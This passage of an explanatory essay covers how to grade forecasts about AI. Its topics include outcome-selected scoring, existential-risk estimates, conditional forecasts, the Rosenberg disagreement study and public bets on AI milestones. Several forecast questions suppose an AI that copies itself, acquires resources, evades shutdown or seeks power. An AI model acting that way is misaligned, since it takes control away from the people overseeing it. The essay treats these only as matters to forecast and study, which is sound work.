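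They demonstrated this by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which only about a third of the variation was predictable. The perfect forecaster and the "extremist" both knew the predictable part, but the extremist added 2.5 to every forecast, a large exaggeration when outcomes typically differ from the average by about 1.

| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5% of outcomes |
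|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

Chance pushed up most of the highest outcomes, and even the best possible forecaster couldn't have foreseen that. Her forecasts will therefore look too low to anyone who checks only those outcomes.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the same mistake with a supermarket. If nobody buys an item one day, the shop's forecast for it can only have erred by being too high, because no sensible sales forecast is below zero, but this doesn't show that the shop's forecasts are biased. Tichy's solution is to group cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. If the shop's forecasts are unbiased, the items it predicted would sell about ten units should sell about ten on average.

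Lists of AI's surprising successes collect tests that models passed early and show that forecasters gave those results low probabilities. Because these lists select forecasts by outcome, some of the probabilities would look too low even if the forecasters had been perfectly calibrated. A fair check would take every AI event that a group gave about a 5% chance, including those that didn't happen, and count how many did. The 2025 survey and the 2022 tournament come closer to this because the organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers.

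For evaluators who care most about extreme events, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give more weight to some parts of a forecast, such as the probability it gives to very high values. The evaluator sets the weights in advance and applies them to every forecast, whether or not anything extreme happened, so forecasters can no longer score well by always predicting disaster.

### "Only the timing was off"

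In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would read scans better than radiologists within five years, and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that he now calls this "way early". If he meant that there was a 90% chance of this happening within five years, and a 90% chance in the next five if it hadn't, then the chance of it not happening in ten years was only 1%. The delay is strong evidence that his estimate of the pace was wrong.

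Hinton admits that he got more than the date wrong. He hadn't realised that hospitals would order more scans once reading them became cheaper. He had also based his idea of the job on one former student, who read scans all day and never spoke to anybody, but most radiologists do much more than that. His claim about the technology may have been early, since regulators have now approved about 100 AI systems for reading scans. But his claim about jobs rested on a mistaken account of how hospitals work, which a later date wouldn't correct.

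The excuse is much better for the company leaders in Todd's tally, because most of what they predicted did happen, though it sometimes took three times as long as they expected.

People who expected slow progress use the same excuse. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that Ajeya Cotra's model had sound premises but gave a date about 20 years too late. To her credit, in 2022 she moved her own forecast to 2040, long before anyone could say the original had failed. A forecaster can keep waiting until the deadline and then saying "not yet" forever, but a public revision gives graders something new to score.

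### "It nearly happened"

Graders don't need to excuse a numerical forecast as nearly right, because the score already measures how close it was. For example, the 2025 survey's forecast of 88% for SWE-bench was seven points too high.

For yes-or-no questions, a near miss supports a forecaster's view only if her rivals didn't expect it. Suppose she gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI would solve a Millennium Problem and a journal would publish the proof. If an AI solves the problem in time but the journal doesn't publish until 2027, her forecast counts as a miss. But most people who gave it a 2% chance would also have thought an unpublished solution unlikely, so the solution still favours her view of AI over theirs. The same proof wouldn't support Musk's prediction about AI smarter than any human, because many people who rejected that prediction could have expected AI to do well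 at mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

### "Events with a 5% chance do occur"

This is true, but a rival's forecast can still do better. The solution of a Millennium Problem in 2026 was six times as likely under a forecast of 30% as under one of 5%, so it favoured the forecasters who had said 30% by six to one.

A grader can test a claim of bad luck when there are many events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent events a 5% chance. If she is right, one will happen on average, three or more will happen about 8% of the time, and five or more about once in 400 times. If five do happen, she can still argue that the events were related and that she was unlucky only once. That may be true, but her case would be stronger if she had said beforehand that the events would succeed or fail together.

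She can use that argument for one set of forecasts. If she sees the results, makes new 5% forecasts for the following year, and they fail together again, she has to blame bad luck a second time. Two such years in a row should also happen about once in 400 times, so a mistake in her method would then be a much more likely explanation.

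## Can warnings of catastrophe and conditional forecasts be tested?

A grader with twenty forecasts of 5% may be able to tell bad luck from a bad method. A forecast of human extinction is a single case, and no one would be alive to grade it if it came true.

Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100, and another gives 0.1%. If people are still here in 2101, the first gets a Brier penalty of 0.01 and the second almost none. But survival is only 1.11 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Nobody can score the forecasts if humanity is wiped out, so the scoring rule stops being proper. A forecaster who cared only about her score would say 0%, whatever she believed.

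Some warnings are easier to test. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) put questions like the first four below to people who disagreed about the danger from AI.

| Claim | When a grader could rule on it |
|---|---|
| Testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | By the end of 2030 |
| Before 2100, AI will kill more than 60% of people within five years | Survivors could confirm it; otherwise in 2100 |
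| AI will cause human extinction by 2100 | In 2100, but only if the answer is no |
| AI will reduce humanity to under a million people for at least a million years | "Yes" only after a million years |
| A law that nobody passed would have prevented a disaster | Never |

The first two claims can be tested, but not yet. People disagree about them almost as much as about extinction. The worried group's median forecast was a 32% chance that more than 60% of people would die, while the sceptics' was 1%.

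### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar events, as car insurers do, or by deducing it from a theory. Scientists can do both for asteroids. They extrapolate how often large impacts happen from thousands of observed small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming.

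Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no similar events to count and no reliable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Counting the deaths that AI has already caused wouldn't help much. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that the result would apply to today's AI and not to the future systems that people worry about.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe rest on judgement, and they differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

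Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks.

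This conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of their luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. A simpler check uses 300 independent events that one forecaster put at 1%. If her forecasts were right, there would be only a 5% chance that none of the events happened.

A test like this needs hundreds of separate small risks, such as floods and bank failures, and accuracy in forecasting those may not be evidence of accuracy about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record with elections wouldn't lead anyone to believe her. This objection is much harder to answer than the one about sample sizes.

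They suspect the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They also accept some reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but find those reasons less persuasive.

### Can a government do without an estimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject policies, such as restricting AI development, that make sense only if the risk is high.

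The usual reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of extinction, but justifies its cost only if it removes at least half a percentage point of risk. The policy is then worthwhile only if the risk is at least 1%, and a government that adopts it is acting as if the risk were that high. A government that rejects it because nobody knows the risk is still assuming a figure below 1%, but without stating it.

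A reader of the essay added that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can say that restricting AI would probably increase it.

Their best defence is that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must first defend the high estimate. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. The critics are right that every decision implies a threshold, but knowing the threshold doesn't show whether the true risk is above or below it. In this example, the tournament's median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would reject the policy, and the median expert, at 3%, would adopt it.

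Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately. He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so the "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides might have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, someone might say 1/3, because one of the three sides seen has a star.

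An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might have strong evidence for exactly that figure, or she might have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A policymaker would want to know which, because in the second case it may be worth paying for research first. But Lohn's method makes forecasts harder to grade, since scoring rules don't easily reward an honest range, and a range from 0.1% to 99.7% is compatible with almost anything.

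### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

A government deciding whether to pass a law needs to know what would happen with and without it. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend building AGI forecasts around conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change with different levels of investment. Only one of the conditions can occur, so a grader can check only the forecast for that condition.

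Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example with two forecasts about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Forecasters gave a 56% chance that its market value would decline if Microsoft's search engine, Bing, reached a 5% market share, and a 44% chance if it didn't. Suppose Bing falls short and Alphabet's value declines. The 44% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.31, and the 56% forecast would not be scored because its condition wasn't met. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in such cases, which Astral Codex Ten gives as one reason they have been slow to offer conditional bets.

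Voiding forecasts this way makes it slow to build a record. If each law in a set has a 5% chance of passing, a grader needs about 2,000 laws to score 100 forecasts of what happens after one passes. The most influential warnings may never be scored. If economists convince a parliament that a law would cause a recession, the parliament will probably reject it, and nobody will find out whether the economists were right.

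Even a conditional forecast with an excellent score may not show what the law would do. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the US economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. They might win because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be:

| Economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy the next year, whoever wins |
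|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 60% | 40% | 20% |

In this example, the winner has no effect on the economy, but the chance of a bad economy is still 43% if the Democrats win and 27% if they lose, because a win is a sign that the economy was already weak. A forecaster who gave those two figures would be perfectly calibrated, but a voter would be wrong to conclude from them that Democrats harm the economy.

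*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same point about futarchy, a proposal to choose policies using conditional prediction markets. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. A market would correctly give them a lower chance of dying even if the vitamin did nothing.

Forecasts about AI laws have this problem too. A government might pass a strict law only after a frightening accident, so forecasters could reasonably give a higher chance of catastrophe if the law passes than if it doesn't, even if they all think the law would help.

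One remedy is to add conditions. Among the weak economies in the table, the chance of a bad year is 60% whichever party wins, so the false effect disappears. Ten yes-or-no conditions would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but not for an AI system. Astral Codex Ten reports that at least one company tries something like this, but that nobody has studied how well it works. This remedy will still fail if the list leaves out a condition that matters.

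### Replaying history in a strategy game

The Forecasting Research Institute tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game in which rival civilisations build cities, discover technologies and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the method. An AI system reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts the game's state at various points from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers then copy the saved game, change one thing and let both versions run, so they can score forecasts of what happens both with and without the change.

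Researchers have tested conditional forecasts by turning a civilisation into a republic and giving it 500 extra gold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added conditional wording but changed nothing else. When they turned the civilisation into a republic, its score worsened to 0.360, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The conditional wording therefore made little difference to the model's score, but the model was poor at predicting what a new government would do.

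The game also produces many disasters against which forecasts can be checked. Lee and colleagues cite a related analysis of forecasts for civilisations' treasuries. On the longest-range questions, bad outcomes that a model had given only a 10% chance happened about half the time. Discovering such overconfidence in the real world could take generations.

One replay can still mislead, because luck also affects the game. Lee and colleagues propose running the same position many times and comparing a forecast of 30% with how often the event happens, which can't be done for a real election because it happens only once.

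It is uncertain whether skill at Freeciv carries over to real policy, because the game's computer-controlled opponents follow fixed rules, while people change their plans. Across 30 AI models, accuracy on the game's ordinary questions correlated at 0.43 with accuracy on real-world questions, which is encouraging but modest. There is no such figure for the causal questions, and Lee and colleagues describe those experiments as demonstrations.

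### Warnings that people act on

People who hear a warning may prevent the disaster and so make the warning look false. This problem does not arise in Freeciv, because its civilisations are not given the forecasts.

In the 1990s programmers warned that software which stored years as two digits would treat 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments paid for extensive repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. One sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues cited this "Y2K" bug as a theory of doom with little bearing on reality. Others think the repairs prevented a disaster.

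The quiet New Year can't settle the argument, because both sides can explain it. Suppose that, after the repairs, someone who believed in the danger put the chance of a quiet day at 90%, and someone who thought it was a false alarm put it at 99%. The quiet day would then favour the false-alarm view by only 1.1 to 1.

Better evidence comes from places where people ignored the warning. An investigator could take copies of 20 unrepaired programs and set their clocks forward. Suppose the danger theory implies that each has a 30% chance of failing seriously, and the false-alarm theory implies 3%. If five fail, the result favours the danger theory by about 750 to one. If none fail, it favours the false-alarm theory by almost 700 to one. (These figures assume that the programs fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared the same code.)

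Such a test would show whether the faults were real, but not whether they would have brought down banks or power stations. To assess that, an investigator could examine which faults the repair teams found and what depended on each program. Sceptics also point to countries that did much less and had little trouble. This is good evidence only if those countries relied on computers as heavily and didn't benefit from repairs made by foreign suppliers.

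The same problem has already affected forecasts about AI. Of the 11 worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, six lowered their estimates of the risk during the project. Three of the six cited the response of governments and the public as a reason, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. If warnings like theirs helped cause that response, those warnings also made the catastrophe less likely.

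A warning is easier to judge if it comes with two probabilities, one assuming nobody responds and one allowing for the response. For an asteroid, these are the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it and the chance if somebody does. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubted that anyone could separate the two for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product. That makes it hard to say what "no response" would mean.

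Someone who warns about AI can partly avoid this by naming a specific safeguard and predicting what will go wrong in systems without it. Those systems then serve the same purpose as the unrepaired programs. She has to make the prediction in advance, because otherwise she could claim every year without a catastrophe as a success.

### Looking for earlier signs

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 yet, but forecasters who disagree about it can look for an event before 2030 that would change their minds. They call a question about such an event a crux.

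Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her present estimate has to be the average of her possible future ones, weighted by their probabilities, so if it doesn't happen she must lower her estimate to 15.7%:

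$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%$$

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Alice's figures imply that the event has a 49% chance of happening if AI is going to cause a catastrophe, and a 31.5% chance if it isn't. The event is therefore 1.56 times as likely in the first case. Her odds of catastrophe start at one to four, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.56 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28%.

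To compare such questions, researchers calculate how much uncertainty each would remove on average. They measure uncertainty with a quantity called entropy, which is 1 for a probability of 50% and 0 for certainty:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Alice's uncertainty is 0.722 now. It would rise to 0.855 if the event happened and fall to 0.627 if it didn't. Her expected uncertainty after learning the answer is therefore 0.707, a reduction of only 0.015, or about 2%. Even so, this question would have been one of the better ones for the worried group.

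### What the disagreement study found

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the groups made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

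| Event by 2030 | Worried: if it happens | Worried: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| At least three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 40% | 19% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
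| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The first question did the most to bring the groups together. Its answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. Some other questions would probably push the groups apart. For example, both groups thought the safety researchers were unlikely to halve their estimates, and if they don't, the worried group will become more worried.

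By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

### What an outsider could learn

A crux can tell an onlooker more than it tells either side. The worried group gave the testers' discovery a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%, so if it happens it will favour the worried group's view of AI by 25 to one. Suppose an outsider trusts both groups equally before 2030:

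| | Worried group | Sceptics | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the discovery | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 23% | 0.1% | 12% |
| Risk if testers make the discovery | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| Risk if they don't | 22.8% | 0.1% | 10% |

(The first group's current risk is 23% here, rather than 25%, because the table works it out from the group's other medians.)

If testers make the discovery, the outsider will put 96% of her trust in the worried group, and her estimate will double. If they don't, her estimate will fall only a little. But her calculation assumes that whichever group is right about 2030 is also right about catastrophe, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy had almost no relation to beliefs about the long-run risks. An outsider who doubts this assumption should change her estimate less.

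### Why the signs have moved views so little

Part of the reason is that a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will ever rise above 1%, because that alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. She must therefore expect most news to leave her estimate roughly unchanged. Much could also happen between 2030 and 2100 that no early sign would reveal.

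The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants would learn most from progress in making AI safe, and the sceptics from the development of lethal technologies or from an AI caught seeking power. Both groups would be especially impressed if people like themselves changed their minds. Neither expected AI solving new mathematical problems to matter much, so a result like the Navier–Stokes proof may change forecasts of AI's abilities but few people's views of its dangers.

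People may also interpret the same sign differently. If asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine a trivial case that only technically meets the criteria. These interpretations reflect different views of history. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But the two groups gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 40% and 30% respectively.

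There may be better cruxes that nobody has thought of, but they seem hard to find even for less distant questions. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to find early indicators for 293 questions on the prediction market Polymarket. They measured how far the market's forecast moved when the answer to each indicator became known. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

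Several weak signs could still add up to strong evidence. If each sign were 1.56 times as likely before a catastrophe as otherwise, as Alice's was, about 11 independent signs would raise a sceptic's probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for forecasts that combined several events, so nobody knows how much the participants would have changed their forecasts after a series of surprises. Signs about AI also tend to arrive together, so 11 of them might amount to only two or three independent ones.

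Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought agree in advance how much each result should change their views, and stake their reputations on changing them by that much. Such an agreement wouldn't make weak evidence stronger, but it would make it harder for either side to decide afterwards that the evidence had never mattered.

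## What would be a fair test of a prophecy about AI?

Opponents who agree on a test beforehand have to word it before either knows whom the wording will help. People who disagree about AI have sometimes done this by betting in public. The written terms of their bets settled much of what the two sides cared about, but not all of it.

### Kurzweil against Kapor on the Turing test

Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to the winner's charity. Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to identify the computer. Turing left out most of the practical details, such as how long the judges should have.

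*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out detailed rules for judging whether a computer has passed. Each of three judges interviews the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the people. Each side of the wager has one member on the three-person committee that appoints the judges, and those two members choose the third.

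If a computer imitated people so well that the judges could only rank the four at random, it would still meet the ranking rule only 56% of the time. The rules require at least three trials but don't specify how many the computer must pass. Such a computer would have a 92% chance of meeting the ranking rule at least once in three trials, but only an 18% chance of meeting it every time. The committee could therefore decide the bet by choosing how many passes to require.

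The bet is still open. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported in June that two language models had convinced people they were human, but only a test under the bet's rules counts. Kurzweil himself rejected a chatbot's claimed pass in 2014 and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In October 2025, forecasters answering a Metaculus question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

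One remaining dispute is over the requirement that a computer pretend to be a person for hours. A commenter on the prediction-market question *AGI When?* argued that no company will train an AI to lie that much, so Kurzweil could lose under the bet's rules even if machines were intelligent enough to win. The two men may change any rule that proves unfair or contradicts Turing's intent, but by 2029 both will know which of them a change would help.

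### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Mathematical Olympiad

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked their reputations instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, under the same time limits as the contestants. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded the terms in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance of a gold, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. A gold would favour Yudkowsky by two to one, and no gold would favour Christiano by 1.1 to one. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky didn't bet on that.

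Christiano required an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", so the wording left unclear whether a newer model could be tested on an old paper. Traders argued about this on the play-money market Manifold, under the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Christiano ruled it out. Before the July 2025 contest, he added that partial credit wouldn't count and that a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

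The gap turned out not to matter. Google and OpenAI both announced in July 2025 that their systems had scored 35 out of 42, exactly enough for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). Christiano confirmed that the event had happened. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that a contestant's results can change dramatically if they get extra time, have the problems reworded or can choose among several answers. He declined to comment on results whose methods a company hadn't disclosed in advance. The Olympiad's graders had marked Google's answers, but OpenAI had used three former medallists to mark its answers.

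People still disagree about what the result proved. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, the hardest, so Christiano's more confident forecast held. Several AI systems got perfect scores in 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*, but that was a year too late to count. Yudkowsky won even though he had given the event only a 16% chance, which gets a Brier penalty of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano's 8%. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance that AI transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He first suggested that observers should in that case give Yudkowsky's views twice the weight of his own, but later accepted that this was too much for a question neither of them had studied closely.

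### Marcus against Brundage on ten tasks

In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. It lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours, and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The four hardest are writing Pulitzer-worthy books, writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, making Nobel-worthy discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

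If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Gary Marcus chooses, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. In an ordinary bet for money, Brundage would need to be 91% sure of winning to accept those odds, but both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The result only determines who picks the charities, so the odds are poor evidence of what either man believes.

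The terms prevent some likely disputes. AI must be able to do each task with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, and ten completely separate systems do not count. A later amendment to the proofs task requires success on all 20 of 20 papers. This is a severe standard, because a system that converted 95% of papers correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The amendment also limits how much background reading the proofs may require, but leaves the page limit blank.

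Even if AI does all six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the four hardest, so at least one must be a book, a screenplay or a discovery. The judges have broad discretion over these. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is the obvious candidate for a discovery, but it may not count, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and running the 10,000 agents may have cost more than $1 million. The bet is still running. Early in 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance of winning at 83%. In September 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, still listed avoiding invented facts and writing Pulitzer-worthy novels among the things machines struggle with.

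### Reputational bets and scorecards

Christiano's promise to raise his estimate resembles the "reputational bets" that Tetlock and colleagues propose between rival schools of thought. Each school would first show that it can explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction, and then the two would design a study together. They would agree on how far each result should change each side's mind, and each side would say how likely it thinks that result is and which excuses it gives up in advance. To balance the choice of questions, the sides would take turns proposing ones that the other should find hard.

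One example is a dispute about whether experts are better than other people at forecasting more than five years ahead. The sceptics might expect an advantage of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the optimists an advantage of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both sides' expectations follow bell curves, a result of 0.4 would favour the optimists by about 800 to one, and a result of zero would favour the sceptics by almost four to one. A result of 0.1 would barely favour either side, but without these figures both could claim that it supported them.

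The loser can still explain the result away, so reviewers score each side on how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome findings, which Tetlock and colleagues call "Threat Deflection", and on whether its explanation leads to new, testable predictions, which they call "Generativity". A side that blames poor working conditions for its experts' failure scores high on deflection, but it can make up for this by predicting how much its experts would improve under better conditions. A side fails if it goes back on its bet and offers no testable reason. Tetlock and colleagues admit that reviewers will disagree about ordinary cases, but expect the extreme ones to be clear.

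Elon Musk would probably do badly on such a scorecard. His forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, without explaining the earlier miss. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no answer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* does much better, because it publicly abandons a forecast for the end of 2026 ten months before the deadline.

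### When only the winner gets a prize

A tournament can test many forecasters at once, but a single prize encourages them to exaggerate. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) imagine two people forecasting one event. Ann believes its probability is 80%, and her rival says 90%. If Ann reports her true belief, she gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95% instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

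They prove that no contest can always make honesty the single best strategy unless it chooses the winner partly by chance. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance of the prize. With two forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{B_{\text{rival}} - B_{\text{own}}}{2}$$

where $B$ is the Brier score. Ann now expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%, so honesty pays.

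A lottery on one event, however, is close to a coin toss. When there are many events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. This version requires independent events, but the outcomes of questions about AI tend to be correlated.

### Why money bets work badly for distant or disastrous outcomes

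In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that, by the end of 2033, US output per person would rise within about a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out unusually careful terms. They name the official data series, exclude rebounds from recessions, and specify what happens if the figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%. They also exclude AI systems from the population, in case official statistics start counting them.

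MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of such growth. But if the economy booms, the winners may already be rich, so an extra dollar would matter less to them. Someone who expected a dollar to be worth half as much to her in a boom would accept these odds only if she put the chance above 33%. The stakes rise with inflation, but that doesn't account for the winners being richer.

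Waiting also costs money. Long Bets, the service that administers the Turing test wager, invests the stakes but keeps half of the growth for the foundation that runs it, according to Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. If $20,000 grew by 6% a year for 27 years, it would become about $96,000. Keeping only half of each year's growth would reduce that to about $44,000, so a donor who cares about the charity would do better to invest the money herself. The growth bet avoids this by leaving the money with the bettors, but then each has to trust the others to pay seven years later.

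Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. The usual solution is to pay the pessimist now and have her repay more if people survive. For example, she might receive $10,000 today and owe $20,000 in three years, which is equivalent to a loan at 26% a year. With a bank loan at 10%, she would owe only $13,310, and she wouldn't have to repay that either if everyone were dead. The bank loan is therefore the better deal for her, however sure she is of disaster. She might still bet for publicity, which was part of the motive in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*.

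Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into a similar problem when they discussed betting on economic growth. Yudkowsky expected the world to end before any long period of fast growth, so Christiano could offer to pay him only when the end looked close. For disasters that leave survivors, Tetlock and colleagues prefer reputational stakes and the logarithmic score. If a disaster happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get almost the same Brier score, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2.

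### A test of whether AI has taken over AI research

Suppose an enthusiast prophesies that AI will take over AI research by the end of 2028. He might mean that AI will be able to do the research without people, or that companies will let it. Either could happen without the other, so a fair test needs a question about each. The answer to either question can be yes even if people still set a company's budget and overall goals.

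| Part | Ability question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI working alone matches the company's usual teams of people and AI | AI chooses, runs and interprets experiments without a person approving each one |
| Threshold | Outside assessors prefer the AI's result in at least 40 of 100 projects | Such experiments use at least 80% of the company's computing power for research |
| Companies | Any of the five with the most computing power | The same |
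| Date | Projects completed by 31 December 2028 | October to December 2028 |
| Source | An independent inspector's report | Company records, which the inspector reads |
| Judge | A panel of three, with a ruling by 30 June 2029 | The same |

To answer the ability question, the inspector draws 100 projects at random from the company's plans. The company does each one twice, once with AI alone and once with its usual team, using the same computing power and deadline. It must name its AI system beforehand and gets only one attempt, as in Christiano's rules. The assessors don't know which results came from the AI.

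A threshold of 40 rather than 50 avoids the flaw in the Turing test's ranking rule. An AI exactly as good as the teams would fail to reach 50 almost half the time but would reach 40 about 98% of the time. A clearly worse one, whose results the assessors preferred 30% of the time, would reach 40 only about 2% of the time. These figures assume the projects are independent.

A fair test would use the existing trend as its baseline. If AI controlled 10% of research computing at the end of 2026 and 20% a year later, extending the trend in a straight line would give 30% at the end of 2028, and an S-shaped curve would give 36%. A result of 35% would then be a success for whoever extended the trend, even though an enthusiast could call it rapid progress and a sceptic a failed takeover.

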